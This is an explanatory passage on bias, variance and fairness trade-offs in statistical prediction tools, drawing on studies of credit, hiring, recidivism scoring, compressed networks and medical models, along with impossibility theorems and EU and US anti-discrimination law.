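(For yes/no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the typical prediction is wrong.) Each difference calls for its own remedy, as a bank might find:

| Difference in | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | An additive formula suits salaried borrowers but not the self-employed | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The bank has few records of recent immigrants | More records, especially of that group |
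| Noise | The recorded facts say little about young borrowers | Other facts about them |

Chen and colleagues warn that regularisation may not preserve fairness. It can place most of the bias it adds on a small group whose pattern differs from the majority's. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves a related result for models that compromise between two groups. Learning from limited data changes the groups' expected errors unequally, and this inequality is one of the leading terms in the estimation error.

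If the groups differ in noise, even the best possible model has unequal error rates. The bank can then equalise them only by collecting new facts or by making its predictions for some people worse than necessary. Chen and colleagues think it is hard to justify deliberately worse predictions in medicine, where errors can be fatal.

Researchers used census records of 32,561 people to test a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45 percent of the high-earning women and 39 percent of the high-earning men. When they increased the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people, this gap shrank by 40 percent. They estimated that with unlimited data it would level off at about four percentage points. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of the high-earning women but only 16 percent of the men, so more detailed job categories might reduce the gap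 in that group.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues predicted which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using notes staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Hispanic patients got the most accurate predictions, although White patients made up 71 percent of the data. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, although nearly the same share of each group died (about 11 and 10 percent). A group's size and death rate therefore don't fully explain its error rate. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups.

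In preliminary tests, separate models for each group made more errors for both groups than a shared model did, because each had fewer examples to learn from. The assumption that one pattern fits everybody was therefore a useful bias for both groups. *AI biases as asymmetries* suggests, citing John Rawls, that an unfair inequality may be acceptable if even the worst-off benefit from the system and no fairer one is feasible. A shared model might meet these conditions when the alternative is two separate ones, but not when the developers could easily collect more data about the group it serves badly.

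Chen and colleagues assume the recorded outcomes are correct. If a bank's records overstate defaults in one group, adding more records of the same kind will only make the model more confident in the error.

### What simplification costs a disadvantaged group

Simple rules leave out facts by design. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that this can reduce both efficiency, the quality of the people selected, and equity, the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group.

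In their illustration, an applicant needs two qualifications to be productive, and having only one is worth almost nothing. With some invented numbers that fit their conditions, 1,000 applicants from each group might look like this:

| Qualifications | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 20 |
| First only | 180 | 80 |
| Second only | 80 | 180 |
| Neither | 20 | 720 |

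A college with 500 places that checks only the first qualification has to pick at random from the 1,000 applicants who have it. On average, it admits 370 productive students and 50 students from the disadvantaged group. If it first admits the 20 disadvantaged applicants with both qualifications and then fills the other places at random from the remaining 980, these averages rise to about 373 and 59.

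By the theorem, every rule of this kind can be improved in some such way. This covers rules that leave out certain facts and decision trees that check only a few. A more general version covers any rule that ignores group membership and lumps together people of different productivity. That would include tallying if people with more points are more productive on average.

The most accurate rule is not necessarily the fairest. A college that checked both qualifications could fill all 500 places with productive students, but at most 20 would come from the disadvantaged group, compared with 50 under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that this makes simplicity look fair, but reply that the third rule still beats the simple one on both counts. However, the third rule ranks a disadvantaged applicant with both qualifications above an advantaged applicant with the same ones. Like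 the employer who uses group means, it treats equal evidence unequally, though in the disadvantaged group's favour.

A second theorem shows how simplification can produce statistical discrimination. When the college knows both qualifications, an applicant's group adds no information. If the college ignores the second qualification, group membership becomes informative, because among applicants with the first qualification, 80 percent of the advantaged are productive but only 20 percent of the disadvantaged are. A college that cares only about productivity then has a reason to prefer the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that using group membership in this way always raises efficiency and lowers equity.

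They give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays can no longer show them, and if good essays are rarer in their group, the college can use group membership to guess the quality of a student's essay. Something similar may have happened when American cities and states barred employers from asking about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in employer callbacks grew after such bans. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess who had a criminal record.

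These proofs rest on demanding assumptions. Group membership must not help predict productivity once all the other facts are known, and the disadvantaged group must make up a smaller share of people at each higher level of productivity. More importantly, the proofs compare the simple rule with the true pattern, which the decision maker is assumed to know, so there is no training sample and no variance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan count regularised models as simplifications too, but a bank with 200 records does not know the true pattern. Its alternative to a simple rule is a complicated one full of estimation errors, which may be worst for a group with few records. The theorem establishes that simplicity reduces equity, but a bank would still have to measure whether the complicated model it could train does better.

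### What compressed networks lose

Developers often shrink a neural network so it can run on a phone. One method, pruning, deletes most of the network's weights. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that pruned and unpruned networks had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small set of images.

A follow-up by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, examined which people those images showed. The researchers trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Deleting 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent, but the additional errors were spread unevenly:

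| Error | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a non-blond man blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Calls a non-blond woman blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Misses a blond man | 63% | 68% |
| Misses a blond woman | 19% | 27% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that pruning raised false positives by about 50 percent for men and 6 percent for women. They connect this with the training data, where blond men made up less than 1 percent of the pictures and blond women 14 percent. In their view, pruning preserves overall performance by making the model worse on rare cases. False negatives fit that account less well, because the rate of missed blond people rose more for women than for men, in both absolute and relative terms. The evidence on age is more consistent, as the total error rate rose by 36 percent for older people and by 21 percent for younger ones.

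The full network already missed nearly two-thirds of blond men, which its overall accuracy of 94.7 percent hides. To find such failures, developers need to know who belongs to which group, and they often don't. Hooker and colleagues suggest having people inspect the images on which pruned and full networks disagree, since these include many rare and difficult cases. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that storing each weight less precisely, another way to compress a network, affects different classes of image much less than pruning does.

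### Decisions that depend on chance

A more flexible model could reduce some of these inequalities, but it might have higher variance, which can also be unfair. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models on different samples from the same records of American defendants. All 100 predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another, so that defendant's prediction depended on which sample a developer happened to use.

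The researchers measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples agree about a person. If a share p of the models predict reoffending, it is about

1 − 2p(1 − p)

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree, 0.82 when they split 90 to 10, and 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, which means the model's prediction for them was little better than a coin toss. Nobody could see this by looking at a single model.

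Variance also makes unfairness hard to measure. Individual models in these experiments had very different error rates for different groups, but the differences mostly cancelled out when Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models. For the defendants, the average false alarm rate was 14.7 percent for non-white people and 12.6 percent for white people, a smaller gap than many earlier studies had reported. Cooper and colleagues found nearly equal error rates across groups in almost all the benchmarks they tested. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes later work in which group fairness scores also varied substantially between training runs, and the same model scored very differently depending on design and evaluation choices. A developer could exploit this variation by reporting only the run that looks fairest.

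Cooper and colleagues don't conclude that machine learning is fair. Equal error rates are only one standard, and the models might all make the same wrong prediction. They propose combining many models and making no prediction when self-consistency is below 0.75. On a set of income records, the combined model had an error rate of 8 percent for the people it classified, while single models had an error rate of 17 percent for everyone. The combined model would have been wrong about close to 40 percent of the people it left unclassified. Someone else has to decide those cases, which included a larger share of the men than of the women. With ordinary random forests, the system would have made no prediction for almost half of the defendants.

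Using a steadier, more biased method is another way to make decisions less arbitrary. Steadiness alone doesn't make a method good, since a bank that refuses every applicant is perfectly self-consistent, but a regularised model can be both steadier and more accurate than a flexible one. Simplifying the model is not the only way to achieve this. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks to diagnose medical images. Networks in the same set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer, yet they disagreed on 1 percent of the images in one blood cell dataset and 50 percent in one breast scan dataset.

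They also compared two sizes of network. In two of the five kinds of image, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 10 and 13 points. In the other three, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much. This fits double descent, where very large models can have low variance. But they varied only the starting weights, so the experiment doesn't measure variance from different training data.

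Some images got the same wrong diagnosis from every network. Comparing models can't reveal these errors, and the same patients would suffer from them whichever network a hospital picked. Bias differs morally from variance in an important way, because it can make every model fail the same people. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, almost every good borrower can get a loan from at least one bank, but if the banks share the same bias, a tenth of good borrowers can't get a loan anywhere. Lockfisch and colleagues say that disagreement between models can be beneficial when it avoids such systemic exclusion, although they consider disagreement a serious risk in medicine.

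### COMPAS and the two-feature model

The defendants in Cooper's experiments come from research on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the tool uses defendants' answers to 137 questions asked after arrest, such as whether a parent ever went to prison. It scores risk from 1 to 10, and 8 or more counts as high risk.

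Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with a linear model that used only two features, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The linear model was right about 67 percent of the time and COMPAS about 65 percent, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). They also recruited 400 people online, most with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and showed each 50 short descriptions of defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives their average accuracy as 62 percent.

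Advocates of simple rules have emphasized this result. *Psychological AI*, which recommends designing algorithms around principles of human psychology, uses COMPAS as an example of a complex secret model that does no better than untrained people. The comparison is good evidence that most of the 137 questions add little, but weaker evidence that ignoring them improves accuracy, since the two models scored almost the same. Farid's explanation is that COMPAS has reached a ceiling in accuracy, which would be the case if most of the remaining error were noise.

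The small model has advantages for defendants. A defence lawyer can see how it works, check that the number of convictions is right, and recalculate the score if it isn't. COMPAS is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can do this fully. The small model also doesn't raise a defendant's score because a parent was imprisoned.

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the two-feature model also had almost the same racial inequality as COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The opposite mistake, a low rating for someone who went on to reoffend, was more common for white defendants, according to *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*.

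Part of the reason lies in the data. The counts in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* show that 55 percent of the 3,696 African American defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years, compared with 41 percent of the 3,518 others, although *Bias in AI systems* describes the two groups' actual rates as comparable. A rule that counts convictions the same way for everyone gives higher scores to a group with more of them, including to members who will not reoffend. Fairness measures can conflict in such cases, so a different simple rule might only move the inequality elsewhere.

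The records may also be skewed, because they count arrests. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that arrest rates often differ between groups and that an arrest is not a conviction. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more recorded convictions and more recorded reoffending. Even a two-feature model will learn both, so reducing the number of features cannot correct the skew.

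Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Together with officials' researchers, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program, which labelled 17,500 releases by whether the person went back to prison for a new crime. They then trained simple scoring systems with small whole-number weights. A built-in restriction ensured that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's risk score. They compared these systems with the current tool and with a complex model based on decision trees, testing all of them on people released in 2019:

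| Model | False alarms | Missed reoffenders | Largest group gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points |
| Decision trees | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| Simple scoring | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest of many simple scores | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

The simple system was about as accurate as the decision trees when both kinds of error count equally, and it had a much smaller gap between groups. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who prove that some better rule exists, not that a particular complex model will find it. But on the training data the simple system had the larger gap, 30 points compared with 18 for the decision trees. Its advantage in one test year may therefore not last, and is weak evidence that simplicity made the predictions fairer.

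Arbitrariness was less of a problem than in Cooper's experiments. Singh and Castillo collected 78 scoring systems that were about equally accurate and equally fair. On average, two of the systems agreed on 91 percent of prisoners, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. The researchers suggest that the restriction on rehabilitation and the search for small gaps between groups may have helped by excluding many systems that would have disagreed.

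For the remaining prisoners, the researchers propose using the lowest risk score from any of the 78 systems. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and note that prisoners rarely have the information to challenge a score. The policy reduced false alarms from 43 to 28 percent, partly because choosing the lowest score offsets some of the overestimation of risk that tends to result from the training data. Reoffenders made up about 55 percent of the training cases but only 29 percent of those in the test year, because the researchers could not yet count recently released people as having stayed out of prison.

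The policy also raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17 to 31 percent. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this makes the public less safe, but point out that the current tool misses far more. A comparison of error rates between groups of prisoners leaves out the future victims harmed by the additional misses.

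## Bias introduced on purpose for fairness

Singh and Castillo propose deliberately favouring prisoners in doubtful cases by using the lowest of 78 risk scores. A developer who would rather favour nobody can't build a tool that is neutral by every reasonable standard if the tool makes mistakes and the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in another.

### Why no imperfect tool passes every test

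Suppose a court uses a tool that flags people who are likely to reoffend. It assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups. Half of the first group will reoffend and 30 percent of the second. The tool seems even-handed, because in both groups 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend, and it misses 30 percent of those who will. But these figures also determine how many people it flags wrongly:

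| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of these) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged, if 60% of flags are correct | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False alarm rate** | **47%** | **20%** |

Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm in the first group as in the second. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

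false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group that will reoffend), v is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If v and m are the same in both groups but p is not, the false alarm rates must differ. The only exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, because then v is 1 and the false alarm rate is zero whatever the base rate.

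How much this matters depends on what the court does with a flag. Chouldechova analyses a policy that gives everyone who is flagged the longer of two sentences. If that sentence is 12 months longer, people who would not have reoffended serve an extra 5.6 months on average in the first group and 2.4 months in the second. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support, in which case a false alarm might even be welcome.

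ProPublica complained that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, gave more false alarms for Black defendants than for white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that both sides were right. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, a score that was equally reliable for both had to produce some difference in error rates.

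Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 70 percent, 70 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
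- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A few lines of algebra show why these conflict. Let a be the average score of people who will reoffend and b the average score of those who will not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so

p = pa + (1 − p)b, or p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b

The two balance conditions require a and b to be the same in both groups. For given values of a and b, only one value of p solves the equation, unless a is 1 and b is 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. With equal base rates, a court could meet all three by giving everyone the same score, but the scores would not help it distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three requires nearly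 equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

Fabi and Hagendorff cite this theorem as proof that neutrality is impossible, and add that talk of "debiasing" can hide a contestable value or political stance. A developer does have to choose which kind of equality matters most, but the theorem doesn't justify every inequality. A tool with a false alarm rate of 60 percent in the first group could be improved without giving up anything, and Chen and colleagues found that more data alone narrowed some gaps. The theorem also takes the base rates as given. If heavier policing has inflated one group's recorded rate, part of the conflict between kinds of equality comes from the records.

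### Ways to add a compensating bias

A developer who has decided which inequality to reduce can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, the usual method is to reweight the data. Suppose an employer has records of 600 applicants from one group, of whom managers hired 300, and 400 from another, of whom they hired 100. The overall hiring rate is 40 percent. The developer gives these weights to the records:

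| | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Second group | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 40 percent in both groups, so a model trained on these records is less likely to mark applicants down for belonging to the second group or for traits correlated with it. The correction is sensible if the managers were prejudiced, but it would teach the model something false if the groups really differed in their qualifications.

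During training, a developer can add a penalty for inequality:

total loss = prediction errors + λ × (gap between groups)²

A fairness penalty with weight λ has the same form as the penalties used for regularisation. When λ is zero, training only minimises prediction error, and as λ grows, it allows more error in order to narrow the gap between groups. The developer also has to choose which gap to measure, for example in average scores or in false alarms, and the impossibility results show that narrowing one can widen another.

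After training, a court or employer can set a different decision threshold for each group without changing the model. This is easy to add to a finished product, but whoever applies it must know the group of every person they judge. Reweighting and penalties require that information only for the training data.

The court's tool shows what such changes can cost. In this table, each pair of figures gives the first group and then the second:

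| Policy | False alarms | Missed reoffenders | Correct flags | Errors per 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 47%, 20% | 30%, 30% | 60%, 60% | 613 |
| Fewer flags in first group | 20%, 20% | 70%, 30% | 60%, 60% | 680 |
| More flags in second group | 47%, 47% | 30%, 30% | 60%, 39% | 800 |

The middle policy drops four in seven of the first group's flags at random. The last policy equalises both error rates by replacing just over half of the second group's predictions with random ones that flag 70 percent of people. This helps nobody in the first group. Both policies are close to the worst case because the tool gives only yes-or-no predictions. With finer scores, the court could drop the least certain flags and lose less accuracy.

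### When one bias corrects another

Compensating for bias need not reduce accuracy. In *Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems*, Danks and London argue that developers can use one bias to offset another that they can't remove. If they know how their training data are skewed, they can skew the algorithm in the opposite direction, so that the biased parts form a statistically unbiased system. They regard regularisation as an everyday example. Users can also make the correction, as when a judge who knows about a tool's bias refuses to act on its score alone.

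Singh and Castillo's lowest-score policy is a recent example, since it offset their training data's exaggeration of reoffending. For the test year, when 29 percent of released prisoners reoffended, their published error rates imply these numbers:

| Per 100 released prisoners | Simple scoring | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 31 | 20 |
| Missed reoffenders | 5 | 9 |
| All errors | 35 | 29 |

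The policy also narrowed the largest gap in false alarms between groups, so the added bias made the predictions both more accurate and more equal, but it led to four more missed reoffenders per 100 releases. The policy improved accuracy because the data were skewed in the direction it corrected. If reoffending had been as common after release as in the training data, at 55 percent, the same error rates would have produced slightly more errors with the lowest score (about 30 per 100 instead of 29).

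Danks and London's argument therefore holds only if developers know the nature of the original bias. If a bank's records show twice the true default rate in one district, halving the model's estimate for that district gives the right answer. If the records are accurate, the same correction leads the bank to lend to people who can't repay, which hurts them as well as the bank.

Danks and London also defend some biases that make a system describe the world less accurately. Their example is an algorithm that allocates healthcare. Its decisions will affect who is healthy in future, so training it on present patterns might preserve an injustice. A developer could instead train it on data that reflect the distribution society ought to have. The system would then deviate from a statistical standard to meet a moral one. This reasoning is better suited to allocating resources than to estimating facts.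 A hospital may give a neglected group more appointments, but it shouldn't tell a doctor that a patient is sicker than the evidence suggests.

### Training only on good conduct

Fabi and Hagendorff go further in their second proposal. They want developers to filter training data so that systems learn mainly from people whose conduct is ethically desirable. Some medical AI projects already do something similar by accepting labels only from experts. Fabi and Hagendorff would extend the practice to other fields. For example, an online shop could train its recommendation system only on data from customers who care about their health and the environment.

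Fabi and Hagendorff's most persuasive case is self-driving cars. Some cars learn to drive by linking recordings of the road to a human driver's steering, braking and acceleration. If developers use data from every driver, the car also learns from drunk and aggressive ones. Fabi and Hagendorff suggest that traffic psychologists help identify safe and considerate drivers, and that developers downgrade or exclude data from the rest. A representative sample of drivers is the wrong standard here, because a car should not tailgate as often as the average person does. Crash rates also provide a fairly objective check on the psychologists' judgement, since safer driving should lead to fewer crashes.

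The proposed markers for finding bad drivers include pedal pressure and following distance, but also being young or male, having a low income, and having poor mental health. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drivers have low incomes and 10 percent of them drive dangerously, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. Excluding everyone with a low income would remove 20 of the 60 dangerous drivers, along with 180 safe ones. This is statistical discrimination, and it is unnecessary here because the car's sensors record how each person drives. It might also harm other people if drivers with low incomes use different roads, because the car would have fewer examples from their neighbourhoods and might drive worse there.

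Even a filter based on driving itself would catch only the faults it was designed to detect. A driver with no crashes may still stop less readily for some pedestrians than for others. Some newer systems also rely on general-purpose language models, which bring in human habits from outside the driving data. A 2026 benchmark study by Yoldas and colleagues, listed in Civic and Responsible AI's *Robots, safety, and bias*, found that cars driven by such models can inherit human drivers' biases in yielding to pedestrians.

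The argument is weaker for language models. Fabi and Hagendorff suggest judging texts partly by characteristics of their authors, such as education, occupation, intelligence, language skill and even typing behaviour. They expect lay people to write lower-quality text than journalists, scientists and book authors, and would limit the training data to writing that has passed a check by publishers, reviewers or media agencies, or that comes from highly skilled writers. They acknowledge that everyday text makes a chatbot sound more natural, but worry about the insults and prejudice it contains.

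Good spelling is poor evidence of good values, since many racist texts have been carefully edited and published, and someone who makes grammatical mistakes in a second language may be giving kind and accurate advice. The filter would mostly select for social class. Fabi and Hagendorff themselves cite research showing that people's online behaviour depends heavily on their social position, which is largely inherited and can be affected by injustice. A model trained on the remaining text might also understand dialects and second-language English less well, and so give worse answers to the people whose writing was excluded.

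Evidence suggests that quality filters work this way. In 2020, OpenAI described filtering web pages for GPT-3 by their resemblance to reference texts such as books and Wikipedia. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that kind of filter in 2022 and applied it to American school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, and its ratings didn't correspond to factual accuracy. A cruder method deletes any page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that one such list had removed 42 percent of the documents written in African American English and about 6 percent of those in white-aligned English. The developers had not set out to exclude anyone by income or race in either case.

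Fabi and Hagendorff say little about who should decide what counts as good conduct. They hope to draw the standards from ethical theories, such as those of Kant, Habermas and Rawls, and from developmental psychology, such as Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. Those philosophers disagree with one another. Kohlberg derived his stages from interviews with boys, and in 1982 the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that they undervalued a concern with care and relationships that she heard more often from women. Later studies found little difference between men's and women's scores, but a developer who filtered data by Kohlberg's stages would still be taking a side in the dispute on behalf of every user.

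Language-model developers mostly keep the initial training text broad and instil stated values through later training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. It then learns from an AI system's judgements of which of two answers follows the principles better. OpenAI's "Model Spec", first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave and guides the people who rate answers for training. Developers also filter the initial text, and can do so by content. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported experiments in removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

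These methods evaluate the content of a text or a model's answers, so they don't require ranking authors by education or income. Published principles also give outsiders something specific to dispute, though a company still chooses them. Fabi and Hagendorff could reply that later training treats only the symptoms of bias. The studies of cognitive biases by Itzhak, Cheung and their colleagues only partly support that reply, because such biases may come from either stage of training. A developer who wants to remove insults from the initial training text can also search for them directly, without ranking authors.

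### The law in the European Union

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, so a developer who filtered a hiring system's data by education or language skill would have to ensure that the filtered data still met this requirement.

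Article 10 doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, so developers still have to make the choice that the impossibility results make unavoidable. The article's duty also isn't binding yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring and credit.

Checking for unfair bias often requires personal information that data protection law restricts. A bank can't check whether its model rejects too many people of one ethnicity without some information about ethnicity. The AI Act originally made an exception to these restrictions only for developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI.

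ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* sets strict conditions for using sensitive data. The use must be necessary for finding or correcting a bias, and other data, including artificial or anonymous data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation has to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article permits the newly included organisations to use sensitive data in this way but does not require them to. A company can therefore often choose not to check how its system treats minorities, unless Article 10 or another law requires it to.

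### The law in the United States

American employment law has long covered unintended discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for "disparate impact" if a practice disproportionately screens out one group and isn't justified by the needs of the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that this law suits AI hiring tools well, because the legal test for any screening method is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

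The same law limits how an employer may correct a disparity. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the more accurate ratings that an employer could get by pulling each applicant's score towards the average for their race or sex. It is less clear whether an employer may use group data in training alone, for reweighting or a penalty. Comparing several equally accurate models and choosing one with a smaller gap, as Singh and Castillo did, avoids scoring anyone by group.

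The federal government now opposes much of the law on disparate impact. On June 9, 2026, the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The office reads disparate impact as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and says employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also rejected guidelines that encouraged employers to adopt race-conscious hiring preferences voluntarily, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Three weeks later, the EEOC voted to rescind its rule on voluntary affirmative action plans, as Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and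 EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face liability for disparate impact, because the opinion lacks the force of law. The Justice Department has gone further by removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* notes that obligations under state and local law remain.

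Testing a hiring tool for unequal effects helps employers avoid liability for disparate impact, but the Justice Department now objects to the attention to race that such testing involves. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the department's opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. The courts may settle part of the question. Law360's *Employment Authority* describes a disparate impact case that is headed to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.
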